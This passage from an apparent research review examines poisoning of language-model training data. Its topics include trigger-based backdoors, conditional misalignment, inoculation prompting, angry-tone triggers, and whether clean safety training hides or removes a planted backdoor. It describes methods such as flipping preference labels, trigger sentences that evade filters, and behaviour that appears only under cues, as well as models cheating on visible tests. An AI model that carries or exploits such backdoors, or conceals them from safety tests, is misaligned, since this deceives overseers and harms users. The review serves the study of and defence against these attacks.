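The everyday test questions mention Michael but don't involve lists of numbers, so only the trigger's share can affect the answers. This would explain why the model trained on poisoned lists alone seemed unaffected. Increasing the poisoned examples to 100,000 without adding clean ones leaves $L$ at 0.03, and so does adding any amount of unrelated data. With only 500 poisoned examples, $L$ can't exceed 0.25, however much clean data there is.

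Measurements inside the network support this account. Clarke and colleagues measured how far training shifted one layer's activations in the direction associated with German. In a model trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, the shift was small for every name, at 100 for Michael and 51 for the others. In a model trained on 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, it was 600 for Michael and close to zero for the others.

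The regression formula doesn't explain all the results. A smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer Michael in German without clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned lists, and with 200,000 it always did so. The formula gives an $L$ near 0.03 in both cases. It also implies that more examples of both kinds should strengthen the backdoor. But in an experiment with a misaligned teacher, 70% of answers to Michael were misaligned after training on 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples, compared with only 26% after training on 150,000 of each.

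The training algorithm also matters. Gemma reliably learned the German trait when trained with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter, but never learned it with plain stochastic gradient descent. The regression does not account for this difference, and Clarke and colleagues treat the regression as a simplified hypothesis.

### Misalignment that depends on a cue

More often, harmful training examples are enough to cause misalignment by themselves, and adding clean data changes when the misalignment appears. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Conditional misalignment*, using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In one experiment, they trained the models on recipes that contained poisonous ingredients only if the dish included fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions, but it gave some to questions that mentioned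 fishing or the sea. When a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

They also mixed Betley and colleagues' insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was a system prompt with an instruction to put the answer in a Python string.

| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, no cue | GPT-4o, with cue | GPT-4.1, no cue | GPT-4.1, with cue |
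|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even when only a tenth of the data was clean, the standard questions revealed almost no misalignment. With the cue, the misalignment was as broad as usual and extended to subjects unrelated to code.

Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on the version of this data that had seemed safe, in which users request the insecure code for teaching. The model showed almost no misalignment on standard questions, but its misalignment rate was 7.1% when the questions imitated the educational requests. In GPT-4o, the rate with this cue was only 0.3%.

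Clarke and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B on risky financial advice. Training on 1,500 examples without a trigger made 19% to 25% of its answers misaligned. They then trained it on 6,000 examples marked with a meaningless tag, mixed with 30,000 ordinary instructions. With the tag, 39% to 44% of answers were misaligned, compared with at most 3.6% without it, below the original model's 4.8%. They found no case with this dataset where the misalignment required clean data, since the advice was harmful enough to cause it alone.

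### Inoculation prompting

These results raise doubts about inoculation prompting, a method developers use to limit the harm from bad training data. The developer adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts and leaves it out when people use the model. The request is meant to make the model less likely to adopt the behaviour in general, because the prompt already accounts for it.

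In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in four SFT settings. In one, they trained a model on programs that passed the visible test case by cheating. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the trained model cheated less and wrote correct programs more often than one trained on the unmodified prompts. The method can be sensitive to wording. In another setting, changing "behave" to "respond" in an instruction made it much less effective.

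An inoculation prompt resembles a trigger because it accompanies the bad examples and is absent from normal use. The grading prompt in Clarke and colleagues' reward-hacking test was itself an inoculation prompt. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues had already noticed the problem in a separate 2025 paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained models on insecure code with a system prompt that described the assistant as malicious and evil. The models behaved well by default but became misaligned again under similar prompts, and to some extent under one that only told them they wrote secure code.

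Dubiński and colleagues found that a prompt meaning the opposite of the inoculation prompt could also act as a trigger. They trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character. Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never identified as Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so in 31% of answers. When given the inoculation prompt, the inoculated models did so almost every time. Telling them never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers, although the rates varied greatly between runs. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that, with a newer variant of the method, negating the inoculation prompt often still led to misaligned behaviour.

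According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has begun using inoculation prompting to train its Claude models, after finding that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning. In that setting, the model learns from its own answers and writes out its reasoning before answering. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two features separately, using supervised fine-tuning. Under the inoculation prompt, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned when it had learned from its own answers, compared with 21.6% when it had learned from another model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% after training on answers with written reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier run without it. The two DeepSeek runs also used different prompts or formats for their training answers, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. Some misalignment remained in both tests,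 and they didn't test full reinforcement learning.

The prompts that accompany the clean examples also matter. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) gave clean examples a variety of ordinary prompts and kept the inoculation prompt on the rest. This reduced the unwanted behaviour under prompts that didn't ask for it, but the inoculation prompt could still bring it out. When they replaced some of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones, the prompt's effect weakened roughly in proportion.

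Clean examples that contain the trigger therefore work against a backdoor, while clean examples without it can strengthen one. A developer who wrote the inoculation prompt can add clean examples that contain it, but the victim of a poisoning attack doesn't know what the trigger is.

### Number or share

Clarke and colleagues' results also bear on the dispute over whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters more. Rando and Tramèr's 5% threshold is a share, while the strongest evidence that the number matters more comes from the pretraining experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a trigger that made them write gibberish. One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models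 saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Anthropic, which took part in the study, argues that experiments that poison a fixed percentage of the data are unrealistic because they imply implausible amounts of poison for large models. But Clarke and colleagues' results show that the number of poisoned examples doesn't determine the effect on its own. The same 5,000 poisoned lists produced German in 0% to 72% of triggered answers, depending on the clean data. The share of poisoned examples isn't enough either, because the same share could have a strong effect in a large dataset and none in a small one.

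The regression model is a possible way to connect these findings. With plenty of matched clean examples, $L$ is close to $1/(1+c/n_p)$, which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This may apply to pretraining, since almost all of its text is ordinary writing without the trigger.

In the fine-tuning part of the 250-document study, the datasets always contained as many refusals of untriggered harmful questions as poisoned examples. Only the amount of harmless instruction data varied independently. The study shows that adding unrelated clean data makes little difference, but it didn't test what would happen if the number of refusals changed, or fell to zero, while the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

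Very strong dilution can weaken the effect. With 500 poisoned lists and 25,000 clean ones, the highest rates of German in two runs were 10% and 24%. With 200,000 clean lists, they were 0% and 2%, and there was only about one poisoned example for every three training batches. But poisoning can work with less than one poisoned example per batch. It did with 1,500 poisoned lists, and it did in the pretraining study, where most batches can't have contained any of the 250 documents.

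### What might carry over to preference labels

Preference data may show a similar effect because honest and poisoned pairs often match closely. Rando and Tramèr chose pairs at random from a single dataset, so the triggered and untriggered prompts covered the same subjects in the same format. In the regression model, $q$ would be close to 1.

Clarke and colleagues' clean examples, however, only lacked the trait, whereas honest preference pairs train the model towards the opposite preference. Such pairs could therefore provide a sharper contrast, or they could counteract the poison more strongly.

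The other difference is that a safety test uses harmful requests, which resemble the poisoned prompts. These requests contain the task, so a triggered answer shows $b_{\text{task}}+b_{\text{trig}}$ and an untriggered one shows $b_{\text{task}}$. With the illustrative constants, adding 100,000 clean examples lowers the triggered answer from 0.99 to 0.77 of the full trait and the untriggered one from 0.96 to 0.01. Honest pairs would then mainly hide a preference for harm when the trigger is absent, as clean images did for the digits 0 to 4. Puri and Prakash's reward models are consistent with this, since they had only false labels and needed no trigger. Clean data would be more likely to create a backdoor on subjects unlike those in the poisoned pairs.

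Researchers could test this by training reward models on a fixed set of, for example, 2,000 triggered pairs with flipped labels, plus 0, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 honest pairs from the same source. Every run should use the same number of training steps. A second series could use honest pairs on unrelated subjects, and a third could omit the trigger. The researchers would measure the margin (the safe answer's score minus the harmful answer's) on new pairs with and without the trigger, including pairs on subjects the poisoned pairs don't cover.

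If honest pairs only dilute the poison, adding more of them should steadily raise the triggered margin. If they supply the missing contrast, the untriggered margin should rise while the triggered one stays negative, and the triggered margin might even fall on unfamiliar subjects. Rando and Tramèr's results can't distinguish these possibilities, because at least 90% of the pairs in all their datasets were honest. Repeating the test with DPO would show whether the effect appears directly in a finished model, and training chatbots with PPO against the reward models would show whether it persists through the second stage of RLHF.

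## Triggers made of meaning or tone instead of a fixed word

The 2023 backdoor depended on a word that almost nobody types, although any other fixed string would probably have worked too. A planted exception to safety training can also depend on what a prompt is about or how it sounds. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes syntactic triggers, which consist of specific tokens, from semantic triggers, which consist of meaning. The trigger in Wu and colleagues' DPO experiment, the subject of artificial intelligence, was semantic. Unlike a fixed string, which a prompt either contains or doesn't, a semantic trigger has no exact wording, so the training data alone don't determine how many prompts the exception covers.

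### A backdoor for angry, violent requests

In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to make chatbots unsafe only for angry users who ask for help with violence. Calm users, and angry users with harmless questions, were supposed to get normal answers. To make the poisoned pairs, they took violent prompts from the HH data, added an angry sentence to each and flipped the labels. The anger was usually about something unrelated to the request, such as work, sport or politics.

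The experiments used six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained with SFT on the helpfulness and harmlessness data and then with DPO on the harmlessness data alone. The poisoned pairs contained 100 different angry sentences at a poisoning rate of 1% (roughly 425 pairs) and 2,000 at 10%.

Each model then answered 200 violent prompts containing angry sentences from its training data and 200 containing angry sentences that were not in that data. GPT-4.1 judged which answers were harmful, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 98.5% of a sample. For comparison, Dutta and colleagues trained other models with "SUDO" in place of the angry sentences and gave them the same prompts containing unseen angry sentences.

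| Harmful answers | 1% poison, seen anger | 1% poison, unseen anger | 10% poison, seen anger | 10% poison, unseen anger | 10% "SUDO" poison, unseen anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 43.0% | 42.2% | 80.0% | 77.5% | 32.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 60.0% | 56.0% | 79.5% | 75.8% | 41.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 68.0% | 61.7% | 75.5% | 76.0% | 48.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.0% | 68.8% | 81.7% | 81.2% | 45.8% |
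| Llama-2-7B | 67.5% | 65.7% | 83.9% | 82.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 86.1% | 85.6% | 51.2% |

New wording made little difference. Angry sentences about subjects absent from the training data worked just as well, producing harmful answers to 78% to 87% of prompts when 10% of the training pairs were poisoned. But the trigger generalised less well when all the poisoned pairs shared one angry sentence. Llama-3.1-8B then gave harmful answers to 83.2% of prompts with that sentence and 66.1% of prompts with unseen angry sentences.

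The raw figures overstate the effect of the angry poison, as the last column of the table shows. The "SUDO" models had no flipped pairs with angry sentences, yet they answered a third to a half of the angry, violent requests harmfully. Dutta and colleagues give no figures for models trained on clean data, so the "SUDO" models are the best available baseline. Over that baseline, the angry poison added 17 to 29 percentage points at the 1% poisoning rate and 28 to 46 at the 10% rate.

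The "SUDO" exception itself seems to have spread to other prompts. Raising that poison from 1% to 10% increased harmful answers to angry prompts by 3 to 12 points, although none of those prompts contained the word. One reason may be that 10% poison used roughly half of the 8,578 violent prompts in the harmlessness data, which left far fewer honest pairs to teach the model to refuse violence.

The attack also worked with PPO. At 10% poison, the two models tested gave harmful answers to 69.2% and 75.4% of prompts containing expressions of anger not seen in training. Even at 1% poison, the rates were 57.3% and 65.5%, whereas Rando and Tramèr had found no backdoor in their PPO chatbots at 1%. All of Dutta and colleagues' poison concerned violence, and their models already answered many violent requests, so PPO had harmful answers to reinforce.

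### Why one angry sentence stands in for another

Dutta and colleagues explain the spread with an influence function, which estimates how adding a training example changes the loss on another example. Let $z$ be a poisoned pair and $z'$ an unseen pair with an angry, violent prompt, both labelled in favour of the harmful answer. Let $\phi$ be the gradient of the log-probability of the harmful answer minus that of the safe one. The influence of $z$ on $z'$ is roughly proportional to

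$$\phi(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\phi(z)=\sum_j\frac{1}{\lambda_j}\,\big(\phi(z')\cdot e_j\big)\big(e_j\cdot\phi(z)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss at its minimum. Its eigenvectors $e_j$ are directions in parameter space, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ measure how steeply the clean loss rises along each one. The influence is large when both pairs move the model in the same direction and the clean loss rises only slightly along it.

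Angry requests are rare in the clean data, so the directions that different angry sentences share probably have small values of $\lambda_j$. This extends the earlier explanation of why honest pairs don't cancel a trigger. However, that explanation applies to a very small dose of poison, and Dutta and colleagues did not measure these curvatures in their models.

### A safety check that mixes three kinds of prompt

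To check that the models otherwise behaved normally, Dutta and colleagues tested them on 50 violent prompts without anger, 100 helpfulness prompts without anger and 50 angry helpfulness prompts. At a 10% poisoning rate, between 13% and 28% of the answers were harmful, about the same as for the "SUDO" models. They conclude that the attack leaves normal behaviour intact.

The combined rate can't support much of a conclusion about where the exception stops. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 28.1%, or about 56 answers out of 200, so at least six harmful answers must have gone to helpfulness prompts. If $v$ is the rate on calm violent prompts and $h$ the rate on helpfulness prompts, then

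$$0.25\,v+0.75\,h=0.281$$

With $v=100\%$, $h$ would be about 4%, and the model would be no safer for calm users than for angry ones. With $v=20\%$, $h$ would be about 31%, and anger would have a large effect on the model's answers to violent requests, but the model would also give harmful answers to many people who had asked for nothing harmful. Separate rates for the three kinds of prompt would show which case is closer to the truth.

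### Users who set it off by accident

An attacker who uses a secret word as a trigger can choose when it appears. *BadMoE* (2025) found none of its exact trigger strings in 2,464 ordinary inputs. An angry tone, however, can arise in ordinary conversation, and a refusal may provoke it. Dutta and colleagues simulated this by sending a violent request without anger and, when the model refused, following up with up to three angry messages. The model gave a harmful answer within three attempts in 75% of cases. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have worked about 37% of the time. There was no comparison in which the user calmly repeated the request, so it is unclear how much of this was due to anger rather than persistence.

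Some attackers would want victims to activate a backdoor by accident. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes triggers made of technical terms that users of a particular product would naturally type when asking a normal question.

The poisoned data also lacks a sharp boundary between anger and similar feelings. Three people reviewed a sample of Dutta and colleagues' angry sentences and found that about 97% expressed anger. Most of the others expressed feelings such as frustration, contempt or apathy. A model trained on these sentences may therefore learn a trigger that doesn't exactly match the dictionary definition of "angry".

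The angry sentences are hard to detect by searching for odd strings. They raised a prompt's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text, by only 2.7%, while adding "SUDO" raised it by 59%. Each sentence also appeared only two to four times in the poisoned data. Dutta and colleagues tried cleaning the training data with a filter for out-of-place words, but Llama-3.2-1B's rate of harmful answers to unseen angry prompts fell only from 75.8% to 70.5%.

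A natural trigger can still work poorly. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, used DPO to make models mention Tesla when a trigger was present. "SUDO" raised the rate of mentions by 97 and 99 percentage points in two models, but "please" raised it by only 7 and 3, probably because many unpoisoned prompts also contain "please". Angry requests for violence may have worked as triggers because they are easy to understand but rare.

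### Side effects in two earlier attacks

Two attacks from 2023 and 2024 had goals other than producing harmful answers, but both changed behaviour outside their target. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to praise or criticise a chosen company, product or group. They targeted six names, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees, and used no trigger. They increased the preference data by 1% to 5%, adding pairs whose preferred answers mentioned the name with the desired sentiment.

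They then trained an 11-billion-parameter language model with best-of-N, a simpler alternative to PPO. The language model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the highest-scoring one, and the language model learned to imitate it. After three rounds, 18 of the 24 combinations of name, sentiment and dataset had succeeded, meaning that the wanted mentions had become more frequent and appeared in at least 10% of answers. In ten of the 12 attempts to plant praise, at least 95% of answers contained it, even when the prompt had nothing to do with the name.

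Selection explains how a rare habit can spread this far. Every attack succeeded when the model already produced the wanted mention in more than 5.3% of its answers after SFT. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 32 answers contains the mention is

$$1-(1-0.053)^{32}\approx 82\%$$

A reward model that strongly favours answers that mention the name will then pick one for most prompts, so the next round starts with a much higher rate of mentions. The poisoned pairs did not train the reward model to penalise the name on other subjects. Its accuracy on clean pairs stayed at about 72% on both datasets.

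Baumgärtner and colleagues found criticism harder to plant than praise, and in five cases it appeared in at most 3% of answers. Das and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors. Meaning-based triggers were generally better at producing negative bias, and both kinds of trigger were poor at producing positive bias. The prompts may explain the difference. Das and colleagues' prompts were already about the chosen subject, whereas Baumgärtner and colleagues' model had to mention it without being asked, and unprompted criticism of a company may fit fewer answers than a favourable mention.

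In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make answers longer, which would cost users more when a service charges by length. They flipped 5% of the harmlessness labels in another dataset, choosing pairs in which the rejected answer was longer and a clean reward model gave both answers similar safety scores. After PPO, LLaMA-7B's average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens.

Harmful answers became more common even though the safety scores barely changed. The reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer fell from 69.9% to 69.0%, and a clean reward model scored the finished model's answers slightly higher than before. But a separate classifier marked 9.9% of the answers as harmful, up from 7.4%. When the flipped pairs were chosen at random from those with a longer rejected answer, the classifier marked 13.7% as harmful, while the reward model's safety accuracy stayed at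 69.9%.

In a second experiment, the team flipped labels only on questions containing "How", a fixed word but a very common one. Answers to "How" questions grew from 65 to 81 tokens, and answers to other questions from 62 to 71. The share of harmful answers rose only from 1.9% to 2.6% on "How" questions, but from 8.5% to 14.3% on the other questions, whose labels were unchanged.

Fu and colleagues saw a related effect on triggered prompts, though their poison was designed to make models' answers mention a brand or political subject, not to produce harmful ones. In Qwen-1.5-14B, the share of answers that a judge considered less harmful than the dataset's preferred answer fell from 63% to between 30% and 58%, depending on the subject. In Phi-2, a smaller model, the share hardly changed.

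### Finding where the exception stops

A tester who knows a fixed-string trigger can shorten, move or reorder it. In *BadEngram* (2026), the exact trigger worked 96.6% of the time, its first five tokens 79.8% and the reversed trigger 0.12%. Some fixed triggers are less selective. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that backdoors planted with one word also responded to different words.

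A trigger based on meaning has no obvious list of variations, but some meanings, such as years, can be put in order. Fu and colleagues stated the current year in each training prompt, with honest labels for 2022 and 2023 and poisoned labels for 2024 and 2025. They then scored how helpful the answers were for years on both sides of the 2023–2024 boundary.

| Year in the prompt | Training labels | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-1.5-14B |
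|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| 2023 | Honest | 63.2 | 63.1 |
| 2024 | Poisoned | 27.5 | 18.8 |
| 2025 | Poisoned | 27.2 | 17.9 |
| 2026 | None | 28.2 | 18.7 |
| 2027 | None | 32.1 | 18.7 |

The exception stopped sharply where honest examples began but continued into years with no examples. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) reports a similar result. Its backdoor was supposed to need several trigger words in different parts of the prompt. Without counterexamples in training, two of those words in a single part of the prompt activated it every time at a 10% poisoning rate.

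If this pattern holds for tone, the most informative near-misses are those the honest data rarely cover. For Dutta and colleagues' models, these would include violent requests from frightened, grieving or impatient users, angry requests for help with fraud, and prompts that quote someone else's anger. Dutta and colleagues also built a separate backdoor for fear, which worked about as well as the one for anger, but they reported no test of the anger-trained models on fearful prompts.

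A trigger does not have to appear in the poisoned data. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to behave like the good Terminator of the later films. The model became malicious when told that the year was 1984, the year of the first film, in which the character is a villain. Testing with near-misses built only from the training examples could miss this kind of trigger.

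Results can also depend on the choice of test prompts. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) gave speech models a backdoor triggered by one person's voice. In one model, other people's voices set it off in 0%, 0.2% or 19.5% of recordings, depending on which of three speech collections the recordings came from.

A useful test would change the tone and the request one at a time, and compare each harmful-answer rate with that of a model trained on clean data. Small samples would leave it unclear exactly which prompts act as triggers. With 50 prompts, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Even if none of 200 answers is harmful, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%.

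A tester who doesn't know the trigger must also guess which features matter. Suppose there are five candidates, such as tone, subject, language, date and type of user, with ten values each. Testing one feature at a time with 200 prompts per value takes 10,000 prompts, but could miss a trigger that requires both an angry tone and a violent subject. Testing every pair of values takes 200,000 prompts, and testing every combination of all five features takes 20 million.

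## Whether clean safety training removes a trigger planted earlier

A developer who can't find a trigger might still hope to remove it by training the model further on clean data. Sanderson and colleagues tested this in June 2026 by poisoning either one or two stages of post-training. The planted behaviour almost disappeared when the later stage was clean, but survived when that stage also contained some poison. They conclude that clean training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it, though their experiments don't establish this. Other researchers have found outcomes ranging from complete removal of the planted behaviour to a large increase in it.

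### Poison in one stage or two

The experiments used Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The SFT data consisted of 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests answered with refusals. To poison a refusal example, Sanderson and colleagues added a trigger sentence asking for an honest answer and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 90 of the refusal examples (2%) was enough to make a model comply with more than 90% of new triggered requests and almost no untriggered ones.

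Each model then went through DPO or PPO on the harmlessness part of HH. Poisoned pairs in this stage had the same trigger and flipped labels. Sanderson and colleagues gave the finished models 250 harmful requests that were not in the training data, and read the answers to see which complied. They also scored the answers with a clean reward model.

With clean preference data, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero in all four models, whether the later stage was DPO or PPO. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B with different amounts of poison in SFT and DPO. The numbers of examples are calculated on the assumption that DPO used all of the roughly 42,500 pairs.

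| Poisoned refusals in SFT | Flipped pairs in DPO | Poisoned examples in total | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | Up to 180 | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | About 640 | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | About 850 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | About 450 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | About 300 | 60.8% |

One percent of the SFT refusals is 45 examples, while 1% of the DPO preference pairs is about 425. Sanderson and colleagues add the two percentages anyway, so they treat an attack split between 0.5% in SFT and 1% in DPO as having the same budget as one with 1.5% in DPO alone. Measured in examples, the split attack was about 30% smaller than the DPO-only attack, which makes its success more striking. The attack that reached 60.8% used about a third fewer examples than the split attack that reached 100%, and only half as many flipped pairs, but they describe it as having the larger budget.

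PPO was harder to poison. With clean SFT data, flipping 5% of the reward model's training pairs had almost no effect on the finished model. When 2% of the refusals were poisoned too, the larger models often complied with triggered requests. In Llama, even 0.5% of the refusals, about 22 examples, made triggered answers clearly more harmful if the reward model was also poisoned. Qwen3-1.7B never showed the backdoor after PPO, even with 10% of the reward model's pairs flipped. (The paper labels its main grid of PPO results with the name of this model, apparently by mistake.)

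These results fit the earlier explanation that PPO can reinforce only the answers a model already gives. Poisoned SFT examples teach the model to give harmful answers, which PPO can then reinforce, while DPO trains on harmful answers directly from the dataset.

Sanderson and colleagues also simulated two attackers who don't know about each other and choose different triggers. They poisoned 1% of Llama's SFT refusals with one trigger and 1% of its DPO pairs with the other. The clean reward model gave answers an average score of 1.14 when the prompt had no trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. With both triggers, the scores were close to those with the DPO trigger alone. The flipped DPO pairs therefore contributed much less to the SFT trigger's effect than to the DPO trigger's.

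In the PPO version, with 3% of the reward model's pairs flipped, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect and the reward model's trigger had almost none. One would expect this if the SFT examples had taught the model to answer harmfully after the wrong trigger. But the doses were lower than in most of the single-attacker PPO runs, so the difference in triggers may not be the only reason.

### Why the 2023 study found something different

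Two of these results appear to contradict Rando and Tramèr's. Their trigger didn't work on new prompts after SFT alone, even when 10% of the data was poisoned, while Sanderson and colleagues needed only 90 examples. Rando and Tramèr also report that their attack on RLHF still works when the SFT data is clean, but Sanderson and colleagues found almost no effect in that case.

The SFT data probably explain most of the first conflict, since the newer poisoned answers differ much more from the clean ones. Sanderson and colleagues also took their test requests from the same collection as the poisoned SFT examples, so the trigger did not have to generalise as far. Newer base models may also learn more from a few examples, but neither study separates this effect from that of the change in data.

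The studies also measured harmfulness differently. Sanderson and colleagues counted any answer that agreed to help, even if it gave no harmful detail. Rando and Tramèr compared scores from a clean reward model, which might rate such an answer as fairly harmless. A model that had learned to agree without giving details could look backdoored in one study and safe in the other. This difference might also partly explain why 1.5% random poison in DPO was so effective here, when Pathmanathan and colleagues needed about 4%.

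The second conflict may come from the models' behaviour before PPO. Sanderson and colleagues' SFT data contained thousands of refusals, so an unpoisoned model would rarely have produced a harmful answer for PPO to reward. Rando and Tramèr's SFT models imitated HH answers and were still much more harmful than the models after clean PPO. Even with clean SFT data, they may have complied with harmful requests often enough for a poisoned reward model to reinforce the behaviour. Without figures for those runs, this is a guess. Other differences could matter, including the trigger, which was the single word "SUDO" in Rando and Tramèr's experiments and an ordinary sentence in Sanderson and colleagues'.

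### Hidden or erased

Sanderson and colleagues argue that the harmful answers from the doubly poisoned models confirm that clean training had only deactivated the backdoor. But no model in the two-stage experiments lost its backdoor and then regained it. The researchers trained separate copies of the same SFT model, some on clean preference data and others on poisoned data. The poisoned data included flipped pairs with the trigger throughout the later stage, and these pairs may have prevented the backdoor from disappearing.

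There is still a theoretical reason to expect that clean training might only hide a backdoor. In the ideal solution for RLHF and DPO, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends on its score. Let $\ell$ be the logarithm of the odds that a model gives a safe answer to a prompt and not a harmful one. Then

$$\ell_{\text{after}}=\ell_{\text{before}}+\frac{m}{\beta}$$

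where $m$ is the safe answer's score minus the harmful answer's. Clean preference data give no reason for $m$ to depend on the trigger. If it is the same with and without the trigger, training makes both kinds of prompt safer by the same amount and leaves the gap between them unchanged.

Suppose a poisoned SFT model gives harmful answers to 90% of requests with the trigger and 0.1% of requests without it. Clean training with $m=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ raises the log-odds of a safe answer by 10 in both cases.

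| | Untriggered $\ell$ | Triggered $\ell$ | Gap | Harmful answers when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After poisoned SFT | 6.9 | −2.2 | 9.1 | 90% |
| After clean preference training | 16.9 | 7.8 | 9.1 | 0.04% |

The trained model complies with about one triggered request in 2,400, so a test with 250 such requests would probably produce no harmful answers. But the trigger still has its full effect on the log-odds. New poison would have to lower $\ell$ by 7.8 to make a harmful answer as likely as a safe one, compared with 16.9 in a model that never had the backdoor.

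The example also shows how two attacks that seem to do nothing alone can succeed together. If the new poison lowers $\ell$ by 9.1, a previously unpoisoned model gives a harmful answer to one in 2,400 triggered requests. The model with the hidden backdoor, given the same poison, answers 79% of them harmfully. Sanderson and colleagues call the two stages "additive" for DPO and "complementary" for PPO, but addition on the log-odds scale can produce either pattern.

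Real training doesn't reach the ideal solution, and clean data contain no triggered prompts, so clean training may not shift the model's answers to triggered and untriggered prompts equally. Researchers could check by taking a fixed set of safe and harmful answers and measuring how much the trigger changes their relative probabilities after clean training. If the trigger no longer changed them, the backdoor would be gone by this measure; otherwise, it would still be present despite the near-zero success rate.

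Only Sanderson and colleagues' three-stage experiment put clean training between two poisoned stages, and its result suggests that later poisoning doesn't easily revive a backdoor. They trained Llama and Qwen3-8B with SFT, then DPO, then PPO, and poisoned 5% of the reward model's pairs in every version. When the SFT data were poisoned and DPO was clean, PPO with the poisoned reward model didn't bring the backdoor back. The backdoor did persist through PPO when DPO was poisoned, whether or not the SFT data were poisoned too.

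This doesn't show that clean DPO erased the backdoor, because PPO is poor at finding rare behaviour. In the example above, one pass through about 2,100 triggered prompts would produce, on average, about one harmful answer for PPO to reinforce. DPO on a few flipped pairs would be a more sensitive test, because the dataset already contains the harmful answers.

To control such a test, researchers could give three SFT models the same clean DPO training and then the same small set of flipped pairs. One model would have learned the trigger during SFT, another would never have seen poisoned data, and the third would have learned to give the same harmful answers after a different trigger. If the model with the original trigger picked up the backdoor faster than the unpoisoned one, some effect of the earlier poison must have survived the clean training. That effect might be a general readiness to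 comply after an odd sentence, in which case the model with the different trigger would pick up the backdoor just as quickly.

Even if the backdoor returns faster only for the original trigger, the model could be relearning it more easily, not reviving it, because the flipped pairs teach the link between trigger and harm again. A test for revival should exclude both the trigger and harmful answers from the final training. If the backdoor still came back, the model must have kept the link.

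Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, ran part of this comparison on image classifiers. They used several published methods to remove backdoors, then retrained the networks for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger and carried the attacker's label. The backdoors returned quickly. For networks treated with two of the best removal methods, the attack's average success rates after retraining were about 82% and 85%. Networks that had never been poisoned barely learned the backdoor from the same retraining. The removal methods had therefore left some trace of the poisoning, although this experiment can't show whether retraining revived the old backdoor or the networks just relearned it more easily.

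Min and colleagues also trained poisoned networks on images that contained the real trigger but had correct labels. These networks then resisted the retraining about as well as unpoisoned ones. The equivalent in preference training would be honestly labelled examples whose prompts contain the trigger, which none of Sanderson and colleagues' clean datasets included. A developer would have to know the trigger to create these examples.

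Min and colleagues trace the difference to where each method leaves the network's parameters. After most methods, moving the parameters slightly back towards the backdoored network restored the attack. Training on the real trigger moved them further from that network. Min and colleagues then developed a method that estimates the path away from the backdoored network without knowing the trigger, which made the backdoors harder to restore.

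### A trigger the model recognises but no longer obeys

A model may also stop acting on a trigger while still detecting it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Qwen3-8B models that used tools for tasks such as managing files and bank accounts. In the experiments, the developer doesn't know the attacker's trigger, so they add a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore that trigger, hoping the attacker's backdoor will disappear too.

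Across 115 experiments, adding a second backdoor erased the original in about 56%. In the rest, the original survived fully or in part, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's action. Training the model to behave normally on the known trigger then brought the original backdoor's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 cases.

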